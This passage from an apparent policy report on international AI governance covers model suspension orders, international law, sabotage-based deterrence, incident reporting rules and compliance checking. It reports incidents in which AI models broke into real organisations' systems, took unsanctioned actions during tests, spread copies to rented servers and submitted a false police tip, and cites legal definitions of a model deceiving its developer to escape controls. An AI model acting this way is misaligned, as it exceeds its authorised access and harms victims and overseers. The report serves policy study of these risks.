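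The US Commerce Department acted almost as quickly in June 2026, when it issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide, but the order caused far more dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that did not explain the danger in detail. The company believed officials were reacting to a narrow way around one model's safeguards, which had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

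Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that this kind of letter did not require the review by other departments that a licence application gets (S&P Global, 2026). The department lifted the controls about three weeks after imposing them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether the alarm was false.

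The department probably relied on a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). It had often used such letters to control sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The decision also affected other countries, which had no part in it. A committee of British MPs warned in July that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports.

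Delegated authority needs limits that an official can apply under pressure. The American kill switch bill contains several. The government would have to report its reasons to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court. The order would stay in force during these challenges, which is sensible if the danger is real. But orders would have no expiry date, and if officials failed to answer a company's request within five days, the request would count as refused. A mistaken order could therefore last until a court overturned it.

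Governments could combine these procedures. For example, one official could suspend an agent or a model for a few days, and the suspension would lapse unless a panel of experts from more than one country found the danger credible. Sanctions can wait for consensus because they are less useful than a suspension in the first hours and do more damage if they are mistaken.

### What international law allows

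A government is free to regulate companies on its own territory, block traffic on its own networks and stop buying a foreign product. International law mainly restricts it when it tries to stop an AI system in another country.

States have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice stated this in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The duty requires reasonable efforts, not success. Governments disagree about how far it applies to computer networks. In the Medicare case, the United States may not have breached the duty if American officials did not know about the agent.

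If a state breaches a duty, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling a server abroad. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance. The injured state normally has to demand compliance first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The escape of a private company's agent does not by itself justify countermeasures, because it is not in itself wrongdoing by a state.

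A state can plead necessity even if no one has done wrong. The plea allows it to break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Hungary made this plea after abandoning a joint dam project partly on environmental grounds, but the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and not imminent. A state that disabled a foreign AI system on a 15% probability would probably fail the same test. Australia could not have used the plea either, because statistics on drug subsidies are not an essential interest.

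Neither countermeasures nor necessity can justify force. The UN Charter bans the use and threat of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many governments judge cyber operations by their effects, so a cyber operation that set fire to a data centre would probably count as force. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, it argued that Iraq would have used the reactor to build weapons. Every member of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack.

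### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The first state to build superintelligence might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. Large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, so a government that expects an attack has less reason to start one.

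The paper says it describes this dynamic and does not advocate attacks. It also suggests ways to make the dynamic more stable, such as making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible steps: cyberattacks, corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases destroying data centres or chip factories.

The same paper points out that deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Both conditions are doubtful. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a breakthrough in AI training looks much like any other work in a data centre. If governments attacked every project flagged by a check as good as the one in the earlier example, they would hit about 50 harmless projects along with 9 dangerous ones.

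*Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learn to protect their projects against hacking and other covert attacks, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Sabotage can also make the target more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme became larger and more secret after the Israeli attack.

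Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone approves. That makes an agreement more useful, because agreed thresholds and inspections would lead states to mistake fewer projects for threats. No treaty now forbids a state from building superintelligence, so building it is not a legal wrong that would justify countermeasures. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also change that. Its members would respond to a forbidden project first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting it. But a treaty between some states could not authorise force against a country that had never joined.

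### Proposals for a body that convenes states

Governments have already shown interest in a less drastic arrangement, in which a dangerous development would trigger a meeting. As part of this, they promised at Seoul to work on thresholds. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, they also agreed to work towards consensus on the best response when a model reaches one. The leaders behind the Call for Control suggested an institution to convene states at that point, but did not specify who would attend or what they could decide.

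Researchers have filled in some of these details. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a scientific commission to assess risks, a council of governments to decide on enforcement, an agency to monitor compliance and a body to settle disputes. They sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Risk to global public safety | Joint response |
|---|---|
| Negligible | None required |
| Manageable | Developers need a licence that meets common standards |
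| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until adequate safeguards exist |

They cite nuclear plants as a guide to the risk people tolerate elsewhere. The chance of severe damage to a plant's reactor core must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. No one can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely, so in practice the council would choose between tiers on disputed evidence.

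The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese team, favours a system centred on the United Nations and a joint emergency response modelled on the WHO's expert committee. Scher and colleagues prefer their two-country executive council because fewer members can decide faster. A UN-centred system would have more legitimacy, but the American government would almost certainly reject it.

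*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to creating a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI: AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies play a leading role, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. These objections are strongest against an inspectorate with wide powers, because a body that only calls meetings needs few staff and no agreement on how dangerous AI is.

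Because a meeting requires few resources, the cost-loss rule suggests a low threshold for calling one. Any member could have the right to do so, as in NATO. But 58 confirmed alerts a year would mean more than one meeting a week, and ministers would soon stop attending. Technical officials could meet first and involve ministers only when a second check supported the alert.

States could also meet before a model crosses a threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest existing risk tier, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains. If developers elsewhere gave their governments the same estimates, officials could discuss a response months in advance. Developers would want those estimates kept confidential, because a forecast of a major new model is valuable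 to competitors and investors.

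## Warning other states and handling an incident together

Governments cannot suspend an AI agent or meet to discuss it until someone tells them what it has done. In the 2026 incidents, the warning usually depended on whether an AI company searched its own records and whom it then chose to contact.

### From detection to review

An international response has seven steps. The partners in the table are other governments and private organisations such as testing firms, cloud providers and the owners of affected computers.

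| Step | Companies | Governments | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Record what agents do and search the records | Watch public networks, and report what their own testers see | Report unusual activity on their machines |
| Classify | Describe the event in agreed categories | Publish the categories with worked examples | Use the same categories |
| Notify | Tell the home government, and the victim if known | Staff an office at all hours and pass the warning on | Name a contact who can receive it |
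| Confirm | Supply logs and someone who can explain them | Acknowledge the warning and compare it with local evidence | Check their own computers for the same signs |
| Contain | Suspend the agent and preserve the evidence | Order a suspension if the company has not acted | Switch off copies on machines they control |
| Inform the public | Explain what they know and what they don't | Agree on the facts and the timing with other affected governments | Keep details of unrepaired flaws secret until the agreed time |
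| Review | Open their records to investigators | Publish the findings and correct the rules | Add their own findings |

An incident can go undetected for far longer than any reporting deadline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because the first search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the seven-month delay. A rule could instead require a company that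 finds a first case to search more widely within a fixed time.

The developer is not always best placed to notice an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August. A duty that applied only to developers would not have covered the institute, a government body running an American model.

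Warnings can be false, so the recipient should confirm them by calling back on a number that the two sides exchanged beforehand. Anyone can email a department's generic address, and a forged alert might persuade a government to switch off a rival's service. The recipient should also acknowledge a warning immediately, even if checking the facts takes days, so that the sender knows someone has read it.

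### What the law requires companies to report

New York's reporting duty starts only on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The other three sets of rules in the table are already in force. China's deadlines come from its cybersecurity rules, which are not specific to AI.

| Jurisdiction | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
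|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so raises that risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, the police or another public safety authority |
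| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union, since August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
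| China, since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of damage | One hour for critical infrastructure; four hours for most other network operators | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial internet regulator |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines "undue delay" more exactly. A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In China, an incident must be reported if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or directly costs more than five million yuan (about $700,000).

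In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published non-binding definitions that could connect these laws. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm, and an AI disaster is a serious incident that may exceed a society's capacity to cope.

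The OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal shows how much these definitions leave out. California's law would probably not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. The EU's definition would probably not have covered it either, because the agent reached no personal data and did not seriously disrupt the service. The break-in would be at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but none of the laws in the table requires companies to report every hazard.

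#### Where the duties conflict

The deadlines start at different moments. New York's 72 hours run from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a company discovers a problem on day 0 and needs ten days to decide what it is, its report is due on day 13 in New York and day 15 in California. The two deadlines can therefore fall close together, and if the company needed more than 12 days to decide, New York's would come later.

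The reporting duties also fall on different organisations. The rules for powerful models in California, New York and the EU apply to the developer, while China's cybersecurity rules apply to whoever operates the affected network. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital's network, the Chinese rules might not clearly require the company to report it, because the agent would have damaged someone else's network in another country.

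The hardest conflict is between secrecy rules and warning other states. California can share a report with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (partly listed in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but the list does not include foreign governments. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid anyone from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer could therefore break Chinese law by telling the Kenyan hospital how the developer's agent got in.

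Some of these conflicts have simple remedies. California can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. Governments could likewise agree to accept one report in a common format. New York's form will cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. For international use, it would also need to list the other countries affected. In 2025 the OECD proposed a longer common format with 29 items, only seven of them compulsory.

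GCSP suggests a common definition that would also include stolen model weights, failed biological safeguards and deception that gets around safety measures. It proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, which it says would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. But two of those fields require faster warnings. World Health Organization rules give governments 48 hours to assess a possible international health emergency and then 24 hours to report it, and the nuclear convention requires notification "forthwith". A 72-hour limit suits a company's first full report better than the initial warning.

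### Earlier warning systems

#### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. Each had to maintain its own terminal and ensure that messages reached its head of government promptly. The link used teleprinters instead of telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, so leaders had time to think and didn't have to rely on hurried interpretation of speech. Operators sent test messages every hour.

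American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 hotline messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that it was sending aircraft to help the ship. An alert about a runaway AI agent would serve the same purpose, which is to keep other states from mistaking what is happening for an attack on them.

The original cable was easy to damage, and a farmer in Finland once cut it with a plough. A bigger weakness was that the 1963 agreement did not specify which events required a message. In 1971 the two governments separately agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that could cause a nuclear explosion. A working line also does not help if the other side does not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot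 down a Chinese balloon. The new US-China incident channel still has no public rule for when each side must send or answer an alert.

#### The nuclear notification convention

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of an accident and to warn, directly or through the agency, any other state that the accident may physically affect. The state must give the accident's nature, time and location at once, and further details as they become available. Every member must have a contact point available around the clock. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and an AI agreement would probably have to make a similar exception for AI agents used by militaries and intelligence services.

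After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the IAEA passed information from Japan to other governments, but some complained that it arrived slowly and was hard to interpret. Clerical mistakes can also cause confusion. In June 2008, Slovenia warned its neighbours about a leak at its Krško nuclear plant but used a form meant for exercises, so Austria at first took the warning for a drill.

The convention's main weakness is that the state where the accident happens judges whether it is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French investigators traced it to an area near the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident at its nuclear plant there, and no government sent a notification. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that the duty to notify did not apply. An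 AI agreement would face this problem more often, because AI agents leave no physical trace like radiation that neighbouring states could measure. The agreement should therefore let an affected state request information and oblige the suspected home state to reply.

#### Cyber contact networks

Computer emergency teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990, after self-copying programs had spread across borders faster than the teams could coordinate. Its members know and trust one another, so they exchange technical warnings without waiting for diplomats. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime created a more formal network. Each member must keep a contact point open day and night to help with investigations, for instance by preserving computer data. In May 2024, the UN opened a worldwide directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents.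 The UN checks that the contacts respond, but states join voluntarily and don't have to report incidents.

These networks are probably the best starting point for AI warnings, since many AI incidents will first look like ordinary break-ins. But politics can disrupt them. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, just as misunderstandings became more dangerous. Even when a message gets through, it may not resolve the dispute. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a cyber channel between the American and Russian nuclear risk centres to complain about Russian interference in the US election, but Russia continued to deny it.

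### The false tip in Philadelphia

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

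The public learned of the case two days after the police did. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described this and similar cases and judged that they had minimal real-world effects. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local agency websites. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the affected organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

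For those 81 days the police did not know that the tip came from an AI model, and they might have wasted time on it or bothered a victim's family with it. The harm was small, and requiring an international alert for every false web submission would flood governments with trivial reports. A company could instead tell the affected organisation directly within a few days and send its own government a monthly list of minor cases. If the site had belonged to a foreign police force, that force would not have learned of the incident from a White House briefing unless American officials had passed the information on.

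### The cryptographic weaknesses

The second case involved a discovery that attackers could use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

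| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | The US government receives the findings from the companies |
| Date not public | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learns of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels |
| 2 December | American agencies publicly warn that AI companies have made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, without naming it |
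| 3 December | Britain confirms that the discovery is new and valid, and also withholds the details |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI identify themselves as the source of findings mentioned in the American warning |

The warning reached Britain because the two countries' agencies already exchange secrets. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, referred questions about who made the discovery to the American side. Britain could therefore reassure its citizens that there was no immediate threat, but it could not or would not explain much more.

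Published accounts do not name any other foreign government that received the findings before the public warning, though the United States may have briefed some secretly. According to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026), the European Commission said afterwards that it shared the American concerns, and German authorities did not rule out shortening their timetable for replacing vulnerable cryptography. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their own systems are secure.

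Some companies knew more than the public. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said his company had received a briefing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that, as he understands it, experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He worries that panic will lead to rushed replacements that take important systems out of service.

The companies had a good reason for secrecy. A software bug can be fixed with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who uses the method, and replacing it can take years. If the companies had published their work, attackers could have used it long before most users were safe. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on one proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher.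 Those findings did not affect any system in use. Publishing findings like these while restricting those that affect live systems is a sensible rule.

However, the secrecy was less effective than it seemed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the American agencies also published guidance on which encryption methods operators of sensitive networks should remove, including some widely used to protect websites. Soghoian describes how one respected engineer inferred from the guidance that the hidden attack might concern a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography. A hostile intelligence agency could have made the same guess, but a hospital would not have known what to replace first.

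An intelligence agency also has mixed motives when it receives such a warning, because it may want to use the weakness itself. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds. Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. He wants people outside the security agencies to take part in these decisions. No public evidence shows that the US government already knew of these weaknesses, but other countries would have more reason to trust its warnings if a civilian body shared responsibility for them.

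### An AI agent in three countries

Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian company breaks into the computer systems of a German hospital, a Kenyan payment firm and a Chinese port. The next table starts at hour 0, when the company notices. Its last column lists decisions that no current agreement covers, as far as the public texts show.

| Hour | What has happened | Duties that already exist | Decisions that no current agreement covers |
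|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company's logs show all three break-ins. Nobody is hurt. | California's law probably requires no report. If the company signed the Paris Declaration, it must have a way to stop the agent. | Must the company use it? Must it warn the three victims? |
| 24 | The company has suspended its own copies and told Washington. The hospital and the port have noticed the intrusion, but the payment firm has not. | Under EU cybersecurity law, the hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing. The port must report within one hour if the damage is great enough. | Must Washington tell Kenya? Is the case serious enough for the US-China channel? May Germany share its evidence with Beijing? |
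| 72 | Investigators find that the agent has started another copy on a rented server in Kenya. Journalists have the story. | The hospital owes a fuller report within 72 hours. If the EU's code treats the break-ins as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days. | Who asks Kenya to switch off the copy, and must Kenya do so? Who sees the company's logs? Who speaks to the public first? Who decides that the agent may run again? |

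Most existing duties require a company or hospital to inform its own regulator. EU members must warn one another about a significant cyber incident that affects more than one of them, but that would not help Kenya. Kenya is the last to learn of the intrusion, although only its authorities can order the owner of the rented server to switch off the remaining copy.

Under the illustrative rule drafted earlier, Washington would have had to warn all three governments by hour 24. In a short first message, it could list which systems the agent entered, when, how to recognise it, whether it is still running, and whom to call. It could leave out how the agent got in until the owners had fixed the flaw. China would probably still wonder whether the break-in was deliberate, but it could compare the message with the port's own records and ask whether Germany had received the same account.

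Germany, Kenya and China might then make contradictory public statements, which would add to the suspicion. They could agree to publish only facts that at least two of them had confirmed and to give each other an hour's notice before making a statement. Any government with citizens in immediate danger would need the right to speak sooner.

### Why companies and governments stay silent

A company that reports an incident may give victims the evidence they need to sue. Suppose reporting would cost a company $10 million in legal claims and lost customers, and it has a 20% chance of being caught if it stays silent. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine for silence exceeded $50 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so fines alone will not persuade every company to report.

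Lawmakers can also make reporting cheaper through legal protection. If this reduced the cost of reporting in this example to $100,000, a fine of just over $500,000 would be enough. New York will let companies qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what others did, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). American pilots have stronger protection, as those who report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and an AI version would need similar exceptions so that reckless companies could not escape responsibility by confessing.

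Companies also fear exposing trade secrets. California exempts incident reports from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and even the copies sent to lawmakers may omit what companies describe as trade secrets. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of the incidents. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has concealed something. California therefore also protects whistleblowers, according to the California State Assembly.

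Governments have their own reasons to keep quiet, since a warning can embarrass a national company or reveal how an intelligence agency found the problem. Cybersecurity teams address the second concern by sharing the signs of an attack without saying how they learned of them. They also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how far recipients may pass a message on. A message marked "red" is only for the people who received it, and anyone may publish one marked "clear". The labels are not legally binding, so they work only among recipients who trust each other.

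Publishing technical details can help attackers, which is a reason to delay publication but rarely a reason to tell the victim nothing. Governments could send the affected organisation enough information to protect itself, give trusted engineers the details they need for a repair, and set a date for publication. According to Tanner and colleagues, an American executive order of June 2026 directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse to work with companies and operators of critical infrastructure on finding and repairing flaws. Participation is voluntary. If the clearinghouse accepted foreign members, or at least forwarded warnings to them, the next Kenyan payment firm to be attacked might learn of the break-in before its customers did.

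## Checking compliance and rehearsing the response

If a company or government ignores a promise to report incidents, the other parties may never find out. Governments that agree on warnings, thresholds and shutdowns therefore need ways to check that everyone complies, and to practise their response before a real emergency. Companies have been making voluntary promises about AI safety since 2023, and their record gives some idea of what happens when nobody enforces such promises.

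### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Four more joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, required the framework to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what the company would do if a model reached them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company judges its own compliance and may change its approach as the science develops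 if it explains the change publicly.

Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six companies that failed to publish, but it doesn't mention IBM or Samsung, which also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that two of the six, the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the French developer Mistral, still had not published one by June 2026. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so the office may have a framework from Mistral that the public cannot see.

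Some companies that published safety frameworks have since weakened them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A company in a stag hunt would be expected to do this if it doubted that its rivals would cooperate, but the Seoul promise not to deploy an unsafe model does not depend on what competitors do.

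### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted a report.

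The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It is simpler for small firms, covers AI agents, and has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use them. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that G7 technology ministers welcomed it. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, and those that completed it by 1 September were to be part of the next review.

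These organisations include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Wide participation can spread good habits, but it means the number of reports is a poor measure of how well the world is managing frontier risks. The companies also describe their own practices, so confirming what they do requires other evidence.

### What the compliance studies found

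Researchers have scored companies on several sets of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the pledges that American officials obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. The table compares this study with the two above.

| Study | Sample | Scoring method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies; company documents up to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledges | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
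| Stelling and colleagues | The 12 frameworks published after Seoul | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies; evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators, with grades averaged across seven experts | Anthropic highest with a C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

The two studies used different standards, so the fall from 53% to 18% does not mean that companies became less safe. Wang and colleagues gave a company full credit if there was sufficient public evidence that it had done what it promised. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. On this second standard, a company that copied its competitors' best clause for each criterion would score only 54%.

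No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" that left them uncommitted on major decisions.

#### What the scores cannot show

A framework describes what a company intends to do, which may differ from what it does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. Public statements can also understate what a company does. Eleven of the 16 companies in the White House study scored zero on protecting their models' weights, but a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in public.

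The scores are also a poor measure of quality. A company can earn credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores can't show whether a promise changed anything either, since a company may have planned to test its models anyway.

Scorers have their own interests and opinions. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and that framework came third. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company's people have signed a statement calling for a ban. Both groups disclose these facts and publish their evidence, so readers can check the grades. But the rankings depend on what the scorers chose to count. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in one study and well behind it in the other.

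Even so, reading documents can expose a gap before it causes trouble. At least three months before OpenAI emailed Australia about the Medicare portal, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

### Five ways for states to check one another

Checking a state is harder than checking a company, because a government can help its companies hide what they are doing. The methods below differ in how much a rival would learn from them.

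| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to a rival | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing, vague or weakened promises | Very little, if the documents are public | Yes, but it cannot show what companies actually do |
| Outside testing | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | What the model can do and how to get around its safeguards | Partly: some developers give friendly governments access, and anyone can test a model with published weights |
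| Inspection of data centres | Large training runs that break a limit | Chip designs, software, customers and perhaps model weights | Not between rivals |
| Chip tracking | Hidden or smuggled computing power | Where a country keeps its chips and how many it has | Partly: sales records exist, but smugglers evade them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects, false reports and banned research | Whatever the employee knows, including unrelated secrets | Partly within some countries, hardly at all between rivals |

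#### Testing a rival's models

The United States can already test many Chinese models without asking permission, because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre tested DeepSeek models this way and published the results. Chinese testers can use the leading American models only through the developers' services, if at all, so they cannot examine the weights or remove the safeguards. An agreement on mutual testing would therefore require more of American companies than of Chinese ones.

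Testers also need to know that the model they examined is the one the company uses. A developer can compute a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights, and even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash. But an inspector needs some access to the computers that run the model to check that its hash matches that of the tested model. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions and tools that the company adds later.

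#### Inspecting data centres

The size of a training run determines how easily inspectors can find it. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

A site with about 29,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws about 40 megawatts, as much as a sizeable town. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal such a site. A stricter limit is harder to verify. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, and the hardware would fit in an ordinary office building.

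After finding a site, inspectors have to work out what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, and later relying on tamper-resistant devices in the chips that distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Engineers have not yet built devices that both the US and Chinese governments would trust.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. The inspected state is also allowed to protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers. That is a reasonable compromise in a chemical plant, but it would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre.

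#### Tracking chips

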